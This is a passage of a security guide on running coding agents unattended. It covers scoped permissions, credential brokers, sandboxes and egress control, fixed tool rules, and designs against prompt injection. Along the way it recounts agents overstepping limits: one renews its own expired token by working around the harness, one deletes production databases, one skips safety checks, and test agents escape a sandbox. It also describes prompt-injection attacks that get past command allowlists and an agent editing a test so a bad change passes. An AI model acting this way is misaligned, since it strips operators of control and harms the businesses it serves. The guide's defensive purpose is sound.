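| Push to any branch and merge into the live code | Only to save its work | Push to one new branch and propose a merge |
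| Delete remote branches | No | Nothing |
| Approve other people's pull requests | No | Nothing |
| Email the customer who reported the bug | Useful, not essential | A draft for support staff to send |

OpenAI describes a similar case, in which a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent can propose the change but not merge it, so it may waste someone's time without putting anything harmful into production.

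A weaker version of an action still has effects, though. OpenAI also describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Even if the agent can't send the replies, it has read sensitive records, and their contents may still leave by another route. Drafting is a good substitute for sending when the danger lies in the sending, but it helps much less when the agent should not have seen the records at all.

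The list of permitted actions also goes out of date. A connector that can only read today may gain a write action in its next update. OpenAI advises keeping new actions switched off until the connector's owner has reviewed them. Microsoft reports that an external tool server could expand what it offered without notice after the company had approved it, and that the protocol connecting the two had no way to detect the change.

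### Credentials the agent can use but not keep

Limiting an agent's permissions does little if the agent can find a credential that grants more access. NVIDIA's testers found tokens in code repositories, settings files, command history and the environment variables of running programs. Standard advice for ordinary software is to put secrets in environment variables to keep them off the disk, but if an agent runs commands in the same environment, an attacker only has to get the agent to print them.

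A better arrangement starts by giving the agent its own identity. If the shop's agent uses the developer's account, it can do everything the developer can, and no one can tell from the logs which of them acted. Bengio and colleagues describe an alternative from the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards group, in which the agent acts "on behalf of" a person and proves both who it is and what that person has allowed it to do. An administrator can then cut off the agent without locking out the developer.

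The next step is to issue short-lived tokens that each cover one task. In OpenAI's design, a request for work creates a task token tied to the machine running the agent, the person or system that made the request, and the permitted purpose. The harness exchanges this token for narrower credentials, each for a particular service and action. The organisation can refuse the exchange before any usable credential exists.

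Giving a token a short lifetime does not help if the agent can renew it. During an early test at Microsoft, an agent's GitHub token expired while it was creating a pull request. The agent read its harness's source code and reconstructed the login procedure, in which a program displays a code and a person confirms it. It then asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new access token to disk along with a refresh token, which can be used to get more access tokens. No attacker was involved. A person approved the login, but this gave the agent a credential that the harness was supposed to control.

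Microsoft responded by moving credentials out of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. A broker, a separate service that the agent cannot alter, uses the secret on the agent's behalf. When the agent uploads a branch with the program `git`, the process is as follows:

1. `git` asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a handle, a string that has no value in itself.
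2. `git` sends its request with the handle attached, and the request passes through a proxy outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the tool call now running, that the request is going to the authorised repository, that the operation is the approved one, and that nobody has used the handle before.
4. If all four checks succeed, the proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request.

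The broker keeps the credential out of the sandbox's files, memory and logs, and out of the text the model reads. The programs need no changes. Microsoft gives no figures for attacks before and after it introduced the broker, so the case for it rests on how it works and on the incidents that led to it.

The designs differ most in what a thief gains:

| Design | What a stolen credential is worth |
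|---|---|
| The developer's own long-lived token | Everything the token lets the developer do, usually from any computer, until someone revokes it |
| A long-lived token for the agent's identity | Everything the agent can do in any of its tasks, until someone revokes it |
| A short-lived token for one task and service | The permitted actions on that service until the token expires |
| A short-lived token bound to one machine | The same actions, but only from that machine |
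| A handle from a broker | Nothing outside the proxy, and at most one approved request inside it |

An intruder who steals a refresh token can keep obtaining new short-lived tokens, so the third row applies only if the refresh token is stored elsewhere. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave an issued token valid, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Responders therefore have to end the task and revoke the credential.

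Even with a broker, an attacker who controls the agent can have it make approved requests. If the shop's agent may push to a branch, the attacker can get hostile code onto that branch without seeing a password. The broker also becomes a more attractive target because it can obtain credentials for every agent it serves.

A broker also doesn't protect secrets that appear in ordinary data. Microsoft's agent found a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. The agent quoted it in its report and saved it to its long-term memory, with a note never to use it. The secret was then in two more places that nobody would think to check when changing passwords. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognised secrets from tool output before the model reads it. An organisation without such a filter can at least remove stored secrets from the repositories an agent reads, and replace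 any that have already appeared there.

### Who may start the agent

Narrow credentials are of limited use if the wrong people can direct the agent that uses them. Letting the wrong people direct an agent was the most common failure in NVIDIA's 2026 assessments. Shared chat agents used one person's credentials for anyone on the internal network, so a junior employee could ask for something only a colleague was allowed to see. The testers could often also extract the credentials and use them elsewhere.

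Security engineers call an agent a confused deputy when it has more privileges than the person it acts for. NVIDIA recommends restricting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to those of the person making the request. Microsoft applies the same principle before the model starts work, using the caller's role to determine which tools and credentials the agent receives and which parts of its memory it can read or change. The agent's environment may narrow the caller's authority but never widen it. Without the limits on memory, a low-privileged user could teach a shared agent a behavior that it later applies in an administrator's session.

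Unattended runs complicate this rule, because there may be no caller. If the shop starts its agent whenever a customer files a bug report, the caller is arguably a member of the public, who has no right to read the code. A developer could instead label each report that the agent may work on. The agent then acts on that developer's behalf, and the log records the developer's name. For a job that starts on a timer, a named owner can approve a fixed set of permissions in advance. Bengio and colleagues note that organisations also need a policy for agents that outlast the session in which someone authorised them. The agents' credentials might expire, pass to another person or require fresh authorisation. Expiry seems the safest default for work that nobody is watching.

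Even if only authorised people can start an agent, it may still read text written by others. For example, when a developer authorises a task by labelling a bug report, the agent reads what the customer wrote in that report.

### Combinations to avoid

Two well-known rules address this problem by limiting what an agent may combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

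- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

If an agent can read private data, read untrusted content and send data out, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent send the private data to the attacker. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public bug reports, read private repositories and open pull requests. An attacker could file a bug report containing instructions, then read the private data in the resulting pull request. Willison considers filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks inadequate, and says that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by not giving an agent all three abilities.

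Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stealing data to changing things. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or work without sensitive data, which removes B. It could also send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. Meta says an agent that needs all three in a session should not run autonomously and needs human approval or "another reliable means of validation". An unattended agent can therefore have all three only if it has that other validation. Meta acknowledges that background processes are difficult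 to fit into the rule, and is researching whether oversight models could give the approval instead of a person.

At the start, the shop's agent has all three properties. It reads customers' bug reports, can open a file containing the live database password, and can push code and use the network. Removing the live password and the customer data eliminates most of its access to sensitive systems and data (B). But if the shop's code is confidential, the agent still has some of that access, so the shop must also limit where the agent can send data.

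An agent can also change which properties it has during a run. Meta's example is an agent that browses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses outside communication before it gains access to them. Communication has to end first because any hostile text the agent read online stays in the model's context. A new session removes that text unless a summary or notes file carries it over.

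*New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) calls Meta's rule the best practical advice available, because no defence could reliably detect prompt injection. Willison later added an objection that Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe", although this pair can do harm without any private data. One of the rule's authors accepted the point and described the rule as a minimum bar against the worst consequences of prompt injection.

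The more serious gap appears in one of Meta's examples of a compliant agent. Its "High-Velocity Internal Coder" writes and runs code across a company's infrastructure, with access to some production systems and the power to change them. The agent has B and C, so Meta excludes A by filtering everything it reads by author, which lets through only trusted material. The agent satisfies both Willison's rule and Meta's, but it could still delete a production database if it misunderstood a trusted engineer's request. Meta says its rule does not protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges. Filtering by author also does little when a trusted author passes on hostile text, as the employee did in Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt.

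Microsoft has seen a mistake of this kind. Its engineers had told an agent to switch off virtual machines and release their computing resources only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled an earlier case in which the action had been safe, and went ahead. Nobody had attacked the agent, and it used only permissions it had been given. Both rules help rule out designs, but an agent that follows them still needs the list of actions described earlier.

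### Two incidents in production

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its volume-level backups with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

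According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and when it looked for a token, it found one in an unrelated file. The token was created for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of production volumes. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that the owners had not realised the token allowed such access, and cautions that some details of the incident come from the chatbot's own explanation, which may be wrong.

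Crane blamed the agent, Railway's interface and the way the industry markets AI safety. Others put more of the blame on PocketOS. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked whether Railway would fix the weaknesses that had made the loss worse. One reply said that people would be fine if they did not leave a production key "in a random file", but the forum also had a request for keys with narrower permissions. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. According to a daily.dev summary of Railway's post, the company now delays all deletions by 48 hours, as its web dashboard already did, and is making it easier to limit what a token can do.

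These explanations are compatible. The token was meant for managing domains but could also delete production volumes. A token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion, as would one limited to the test environment. If Railway did not offer such a token, PocketOS could still have kept the broad one off any machine the agent could search.

The second case is more disputed. In December 2025 an interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use to track their spending. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". PC Gamer quotes one of the newspaper's sources as saying that the engineers let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention".

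Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption, attributing it to user error and a misconfigured role. It says any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It also says the event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports Amazon's statement that Kiro requests authorisation by default before any action.

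In its statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. If the newspaper's sources are right, a role without permission to delete that production environment would have prevented the interruption. Whether AI was "the cause" makes little difference to that remedy, because Amazon itself blames a role that was too broad. An engineer might well have hesitated before deleting a live environment, even if Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake. An organisation that removes human approval can no longer count on that hesitation.

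Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among its new safeguards. This is sensible for engineers at work, but an unattended run would have to wait for the reviewer or do without production access.

### Where narrow permissions stop helping

Some tasks need a dangerous permission. Microsoft could not take away its agent's power to switch off virtual machines, because that was the agent's job, but it could limit which machines the agent could reach and have software outside the agent refuse the action unless all five checks had succeeded. Similarly, an agent that investigates faults across a company's systems may be useless if its read access is narrow, because nobody knows in advance which log will explain the fault. In many such cases, it helps to split the work between two agents. One reads widely and writes a report. The other has write access to a single system and carries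 out whatever a person or a fixed rule accepts from the report.

That split introduces another difficulty, because permissions that are harmless one at a time can be harmful in sequence. Suppose the shop's coding agent can write support tickets, and a finance agent can read tickets, look up payments and issue refunds. Anyone who takes control of the coding agent through a bug report can then write a ticket that persuades the finance agent to issue a refund.

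Parisel proposes a way to find such chains before an attacker does. The method draws the company as a tree, with the whole organisation at the top and individual resources at the bottom, and gives any two actions on different resources a distance:

distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. *F* is a weight between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two resources whose only common unit is the whole company are at least 0.5 apart, while two in the same team, two levels below the company, are about 0.03 to 0.06 apart.

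One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Where the link is a shared resource, the method takes the greatest distance between anything the first agent may write and anything the second may read. If that distance reaches the company's chosen threshold, the pair goes on a map of risky connections. The shop's two agents would appear on the map at any threshold up to 0.5, because the code and the payment records belong to different departments. The security team can then examine what the coding agent could do through the finance agent, including issuing refunds.

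Parisel presents the method with a worked example and describes its results as a measure of risky configurations, not evidence that an attack would succeed. The distance also doesn't account for how destructive an action is, so reading a file counts the same as deleting it. A lower threshold finds more chains but gives the security team more to examine. A company with three or four agents could probably find the same problems by writing down what each agent reads and writes.

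Narrow scopes also take work to maintain. Every new kind of task needs its own permissions, and every change to a tool may alter what those permissions allow. As Bengio and colleagues observe, systems with many short-lived agents can't give each one a lasting credential. These systems need an automatic way to issue temporary ones. A scope that is too tight will stop work overnight, as when the shop's agent finds that the discount bug is in a shared library it cannot edit. The next morning, the team may be tempted to grant access to everything. OpenAI suggests telling operators which limit stopped the work and what evidence would justify an exception, and it prefers grants that expire to permanent ones. A team might keep a handful of permission sets for its common tasks and accept that each is slightly too broad for some of them, as long as none lets the agent delete production data or change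 its own limits.

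## Contain what the agent can run, write and contact

After the shop has limited its agent to one repository and one new branch, the agent still has a shell. It can run any program on its machine, write to any file its user account can write to, and connect to any address the network allows. Containment limits these abilities before the run starts. For instance, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code's sandbox sets file and network limits in advance instead of asking about each command. Containment does one of the four jobs of an approval prompt, stopping an action before it has an effect, without needing anyone present.

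### Why the limits belong in the operating system

Suppose the shop's harness checks each command against a list of permitted commands, including the one that runs the tests. When the agent asks to run the tests, the harness allows it, and the tests start as a new program, called a subprocess. The tests are code from the repository, some of which the agent may have just written, and that code can open files, make connections and start further programs. The harness checked only the original request, so it cannot monitor what the subprocess does. According to NVIDIA, attackers often use this gap to reach a restricted tool through a permitted one.

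An operating-system limit applies later, when a program makes a system call to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a connection. A sandbox gives the kernel rules for answering these calls. Every program that starts inside the sandbox inherits the rules, so they apply equally to the agent, a test or a script that the test started. The security company CrowdStrike describes its own version in *Secure Agent Harness Execution*. A supervisor program applies the limits before any of the agent's code runs, and neither the agent nor the harness can widen them afterward.

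*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM Research's test of a proprietary assistant that relied on checking commands. The assistant diagnosed and fixed bugs on GitHub, as the shop's agent might, when a developer put a special label on a report. Its developers permitted only certain shell commands and banned some of their options. The testers found that several permitted commands had lesser-known features for running other programs, and used them to take control of the machine. From there they could reach cloud storage holding copies of other repositories that the assistant served.

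The label did not help either, because the testers hid instructions in parts of a report that GitHub does not display. The product's developers had treated the label as consent to anything the assistant did, but a developer could read the whole visible report, apply the label and still start an attack. If the shop uses labels to start its agent, it has the same weakness. The testers examined only this product and one other, too few to show how common such faults are. They also had access to the source code, though they say a determined outsider could have inferred similar information.

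Command lists have some value as a second line of defence. NVIDIA says that operating-system limits should make them redundant, except as a backup in case the sandbox is misconfigured. CrowdStrike keeps a command filter but says that an unfamiliar form of a dangerous command could get past it.

### Three limits that NVIDIA considers mandatory

Egress control limits where the agent's environment can send data and open connections. NVIDIA recommends denying connections by default and allowing only a short list of addresses. Besides stopping leaks, this prevents hostile code on the agent's machine from connecting to the attacker's server and taking commands from it. Such a connection would give the attacker a live session to explore the company's systems.

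Programs in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and checks each destination's domain name, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Looking up a name can itself leak data, because an attacker can put a secret in the name so that the lookup sends it to a server they control. NVIDIA therefore recommends restricting lookups to trusted servers. CrowdStrike's proxy looks up each name once and connects only to the address it received, so an attacker cannot pass the check with one address and then substitute another.

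Blocking writes outside the workspace, the folder that contains the project, prevents attacks that take effect later. A hostile instruction might have the agent add a line to the file of commands that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, change the settings of `git` so that uploads go to the attacker, or put a doctored copy of Python where other programs will find it. Even if the sandbox works perfectly during the agent's run, these changes can cause harm outside it the next day. Anthropic considers both file and network limits necessary, because an agent with open network access can send out any keys it can read, and an agent that can write anywhere can escape the sandbox and regain network access.

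Some dangerous files are inside the workspace, where the agent has to be able to write. Many harnesses read part of their configuration from the project folder, including standing instructions, the commands that start outside tools, and hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set moments. Harnesses often run hooks and start-up commands outside the sandbox. If the agent adds a hook and it gets into the repository, it may run on the machine of every colleague who downloads the project. NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent from changing these files, wherever they are, without letting the harness offer an approval button. A person who wants to change one would have to edit it by hand.

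Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several flaws in Claude Code to Anthropic, three of which involved code that ran before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a hook in a downloaded project's settings ran as soon as the developer started Claude Code in the project's folder, before the harness had asked whether to trust that folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the answer before it processes the project's settings. In a pipeline, nobody is there to answer, so the harness should take its settings from a location that neither the agent nor an outside contributor can change.

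These files are difficult to protect fully. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, still in beta, confines all of Claude Code, not just its shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the runtime blocks changes to hooks and several other configuration files at the top level of a project. On Linux, however, it decides which files to protect at launch, so it does not cover a repository that the agent downloads or creates during the run. The runtime also has to let Claude Code write to its own settings folder. Unless the user separately blocks changes to the configuration files there, a confined session could leave behind a hook that runs unconfined next time.

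Anthropic recommends reviewing the writable folders after an unattended run. It would be simpler for the shop to discard the whole environment after each run and keep only the proposed changes. NVIDIA also suggests this, or at least a regular rebuild, because old sandboxes accumulate credentials, code from earlier projects and tools that an intruder could use.

### How much each kind of sandbox shares with its host

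Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share of the host, the machine they run on. The kernel is the most important part, because a flaw in a shared kernel can let a program escape every limit the kernel enforces. This is a greater concern with coding agents than with ordinary office software, since agents run code that nobody has reviewed and that an attacker may have written.

| Type | What the agent's code gets | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
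|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux | Restricted access to the host's files and network | The kernel, and any files and programs the rules allow | Little delay, but careful rules |
| Container, such as Docker | Its own set of files and list of running programs | The kernel, and any folders the operator connects | Building and starting the container |
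| Container with gVisor | A substitute kernel that handles its system calls | The host's kernel, with gVisor in between | Some extra work on each system call |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel and a simulated computer | The hardware, the software that divides it up (the hypervisor), and any connected folders | Starting a full operating system |

NVIDIA recommends running agents in a virtual machine or something equally isolated, and says the time this adds is often modest compared with the wait for the model. It prefers gVisor to an ordinary container but warns that gVisor's guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

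Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in gVisor containers on the company's servers, while Claude Code uses a process sandbox and Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine. Anthropic chose an absolute boundary for Cowork because office workers often can't judge a request for an exception. The same reasoning applies to an unattended agent, since no user is present to judge the request.

It also matters how much of the agent is inside the boundary. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but the file-editing tools, hooks and local tool servers run directly on the host. Anthropic says this is not enough for fully unattended runs and recommends putting all of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine. It treats this isolation as essential when the user has switched off permission checks, but as an optional extra defence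 when a reviewer model screens each action. Making isolation optional seems too lenient for an unattended agent with valuable access, because the reviewer is an advisory control and nobody is there to notice its mistakes.

The protection a container gives also depends on its settings. The second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, a platform for building chat agents, ran Python code in a container that allowed connections to any outside address and restricted few system calls. The container held certificates and details of internal services, and it kept files between sessions, so one user might have found another's data. Anyone approving an agent that runs in a container still needs to check what the container can contact, what secrets it holds and when its files are deleted.

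The same questions apply to a virtual machine, since giving it access to the developer's entire home folder would remove much of its benefit. Claude Cowork's virtual machine could originally access only the folder the user selected and Claude's own settings folder. Users can make a folder read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them. A shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software must find where the shortcut leads before checking whether that location is permitted.

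The agent should also have no way to get out of the sandbox by persuasion. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can get a command to run outside it. The first version of Cowork avoided this by keeping the entire agent inside a virtual machine, where no component had the authority to grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the part that talks to the model outside, because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It says that the change reduced security only slightly, because the agent's code still runs inside. An unattended job has less need for this change, because if its virtual machine doesn't start, the run can fail and someone can investigate later.

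Operators can also combine these types of sandbox. CrowdStrike puts process limits inside containers, containers inside a virtual machine, and the virtual machine on a separate network that denies outgoing connections by default. If a task requires a weaker container, the operator approves that exception and relies on the outer layers. CrowdStrike says none of its attack-testing agents has escaped. But it doesn't say how many it has tested or for how long, and a company that sells security products has a reason to publicise such a record.

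### What happens when the agent needs an exception

No list of limits will fit every task. NVIDIA handles this with four tiers:

1. The company forbids access to its most sensitive files outside the workspace, and no user can override this.
2. The agent can read and write freely in the workspace, except for configuration files.
3. The agent can perform specific operations listed in advance, such as reading the one key it needs to reach the company's code server.
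4. The sandbox refuses everything else unless the user approves the individual case.

The fourth tier relies on a person, and an unattended run doesn't have one, so the harness has to refuse the action or keep it blocked while the request waits in a queue. CrowdStrike's harness pauses the command, shows an operator the agent's proposed action and the reason for it, and refuses the command if nobody responds in time.

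By the time someone reads a queued request, the code may have changed or the agent may have tried another approach. It is safer to treat approval as permission for a new run than to execute the old command in a changed environment. The permission should expire with that run because, as NVIDIA warns, an attacker can reuse stored approvals.

When the harness refuses an action, the shop should record the reason in an internal log and give it to the agent, but not post it in reply to the customer's report. CrowdStrike returns the reason so that the agent can look for a permitted alternative instead of repeating the attempt. But Eykholt and colleagues found that the bug-fixing assistant posted detailed responses on GitHub even when an attack had failed, and attackers could use these to improve their next attempt.

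A sandboxed agent may need to ask for permission less often than a team expects. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. At that rate, a job that used to produce 100 prompts would produce about 16. In an unattended run, each of those 16 requests would be refused or queued unless someone had dealt with it in advance. A team could probably find most of them by running the job for a week with a person present and recording each request.

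The 84% drop in prompts is a gain in convenience. It doesn't show that the remaining risk is small, since a sandbox that allowed everything would eliminate every prompt. The drop is still encouraging because Claude Code's sandbox denies network access by default and confines writes to the workspace, so much of the work evidently fits within fairly tight limits. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it measured or what they involved, and its engineers may do work that suits the sandbox unusually well.

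### What an approved connection allows

In a phishing exercise run by Anthropic, Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts, which is a strong argument for enforced limits. All the attempts used the same prompt, so the result isn't a general success rate for phishing. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same script would have done the same, and concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, either by keeping the credentials folder out of the agent's reach or by blocking the connection.

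An unattended agent is exposed in a similar way through its stored task description, which the model treats as the user's words. Hostile text can also spread in unexpected ways. When someone shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat, a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The team added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the text.

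A filter that checks only the destination would have stopped the theft in the phishing exercise, but it did not stop the theft from Claude Cowork, because the files went to an attacker's account at an approved address. Approving a destination by adding it to an allowlist permits everything the agent can do there, possibly under someone else's account.

The shop's list has similar problems. The code-hosting site is also open to attackers, who can create a repository there and put a key to it in a bug report. If the agent follows the report and uploads the shop's code to that repository, a filter that checks only the address will let the upload through. The shop can narrow each entry:

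| Approved destination | What the entry also permits | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting site | Uploads to anyone's repository, given a key | Only the shop's repository and the new branch, using a credential that the proxy adds |
| Company package server | Publishing packages, or fetching unapproved ones from the internet | Downloads of approved packages only |
| Model provider | Uploads to another customer's account | Only requests that carry this session's token |

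Anthropic's web version of Claude Code applies a rule like the first one. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch, then attaches the real credential, much as Microsoft's broker does.

The shop could also remove the code-hosting site from the list. CrowdStrike's standard policy, for example, blocks its agents from uploading code or opening pull requests. The shop's agent would leave its changes in the project folder, and a separate program outside the sandbox would upload them to a new branch. Because `git` can run hooks during an upload, that program would have to ignore any hooks in the agent's folder.

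Somebody has to write the narrower rules, and can get them wrong. In Anthropic's products, the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux feature that restricts system calls) proved dependable, but the proxy Anthropic had built itself failed in the Cowork incident. The company concludes that teams should rely on isolation software that has survived years of attacks, and be wary of the parts they add. A proxy that understands branches and session tokens is one of those added parts, so although it's still worth having, the shop should put a plain firewall behind it to keep a mistake in the proxy from giving the agent access to the whole internet.

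Sandboxes can fail. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the tests were meant to measure the models' hacking ability, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent would attempt something similar. But it shows that a sandbox should not be the only protection against serious loss from a capable agent, especially as OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

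OpenAI found that blocking direct internet access was not enough when a program could still reach shared services inside the company. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) warns that an agent that takes over an approved service can also reach everything that service can. The shop's package server carries this risk because it has to download packages from somewhere. It would be safer to allow connections to a server that holds only packages someone has already approved and has no internet connection of its own.

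OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code that its models write to run in virtual machines. It also uses two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that this code can still reach. Few companies need all of these controls for routine tasks such as fixing a discount code, but most could add a second, independent network limit, since many already have a firewall that could provide it.

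### Harm inside the boundary

Containment cannot detect when an agent uses a permitted tool harmfully. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes the risk that an agent's output is wrong or that an attacker has manipulated it, and treats this as the user's responsibility. A sandbox also doesn't keep data from the model's provider, which receives the prompts and the files the agent reads. A virtual machine can make harmful activity harder to notice, because it hides the agent's work from some of the company's monitoring tools.

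Eykholt and colleagues tested a bug-fixing assistant and showed how an attack can stay within an agent's limits. They wrote bug reports with false error messages, and the assistant often believed the reports even when the messages did not match the code. An attacker could tell it to alter its own copy of the code to fit the false error, and so influence the fix it proposed. The assistant changed only files it was supposed to edit, and the developers received the fix as an ordinary suggestion.

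The shop's agent could also make every discount code take 100% off the price, either by mistake or by following instructions in a bug report. It would edit a file in the workspace, change a test so that the tests still passed, and upload the result to the approved branch. A virtual machine whose network rules permit uploads only to that branch would allow all three steps. If a separate program handled the upload instead, it would pass on the same faulty change.

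## Replace the approver with rules, fixed designs or a reviewer model

A sandbox cannot detect that a change making every order in a shop free is wrong. A colleague who read the change would probably reject it, and so would a test that blocks any discount above 50%, provided the agent cannot edit the test. A fixed rule like this is the most predictable substitute for an approver's decision. Many decisions are too complicated for a rule. For those, the shop can design the agent so that text from outsiders cannot determine its actions, or have a reviewer model judge each action.

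### Fixed rules at the tool boundary

Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, treats the model as an untrusted source of code whose output other software must validate before anything runs. Validation is easiest when a tool takes a few arguments of definite types. Suppose the shop has fixed its discount bug and wants its finance agent to repay the customers who lost money. The agent has a tool called `refund(order, pence, reason)`, and software outside the model applies this rule to every call:

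- `order` must be the number of an order from the last 60 days.
- `pence` must be a whole number from 1 to 2,000, and no more than the customer paid, less any earlier refunds.
- `reason` must be "discount missed", "item returned" or "item missing". For "discount missed", the amount must equal the discount that the shop's records show is owed.
- The software refuses every other call.

The tool has no argument for a destination, so the money can only go back to the card that paid.

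One customer paid the full £64.00 after typing a valid 10% discount code in lower case, so the agent calls `refund(51873, 640, "discount missed")`. The software finds the order, checks the amount against the limits, calculates that the shop owes £6.40, and passes the request to the payment service. Later, the text of a support ticket leads the agent to call `refund(51873, 48000, "approved by manager")`. The order exists, but £480 is more than both the limit and the price paid, and the reason is not on the list. The software refuses the call, and the ticket's wording can't change that because the software never reads the ticket.

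The rule works well for missed discounts because it checks the request against records that neither the customer nor the agent can change. It is less reliable for missing items, since `refund(51873, 1900, "item missing")` would pass whether or not the parcel arrived. The shop could stop accepting that reason in unattended runs and leave those claims for a person to review in the morning.

OpenAI recommends placing such a check as close as possible to the effect, so the payment service should enforce the refund limit. The checking software must also be correct, since an error there defeats the rule. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws that could let an attacker run code in 11 agent frameworks. Goel points out that a mistake in the policy can also create a security gap or block legitimate work.

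The larger difficulty is that a product's built-in controls cannot enforce many sensible rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's file of standing instructions. An automated classifier estimated that the product's built-in permission controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human labelling suggested that the true share was well below that. Permission patterns match things like commands, file paths and web domains, so they cannot enforce "never commit secrets", which depends on what is in the file. A team can write its own check for secrets, but enforcing a rule such as "keep changes small and relevant" would require something that can interpret the change.

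### Designs that limit what hostile text can do

A fixed rule checks a call after the model has proposed it. A team can also restrict what influences the proposal. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs for doing this in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The designs share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so each design limits what the agent can do.

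| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Sway the choice within the list, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
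| Dual LLM | One model reads untrusted text without tools, while another acts without seeing that text | Change the values that pass between them |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Sway the action chosen from the request, but not the reply |

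For example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Before opening the calendar, a plan-then-execute assistant commits to reading it and emailing the boss. A hostile calendar entry then cannot add another action or recipient, though it can still change the body of the email.

For software engineering agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only the dual design. In the shop's case, a model with no tools would read the customer's bug report and fill in a form with the discount code, the expected total and the total charged. Ordinary software would check that the code is a short string of letters and digits and that the totals are numbers. The coding agent would see "save10", £57.60 and £64.00, which leaves an attacker very little room for an instruction. The agent would also miss the customer's remark that the fault only happens on a phone, unless the form has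 a field for that. The form protects only one of the agent's inputs, and the agent may read hostile text elsewhere, such as in a software package's documentation.

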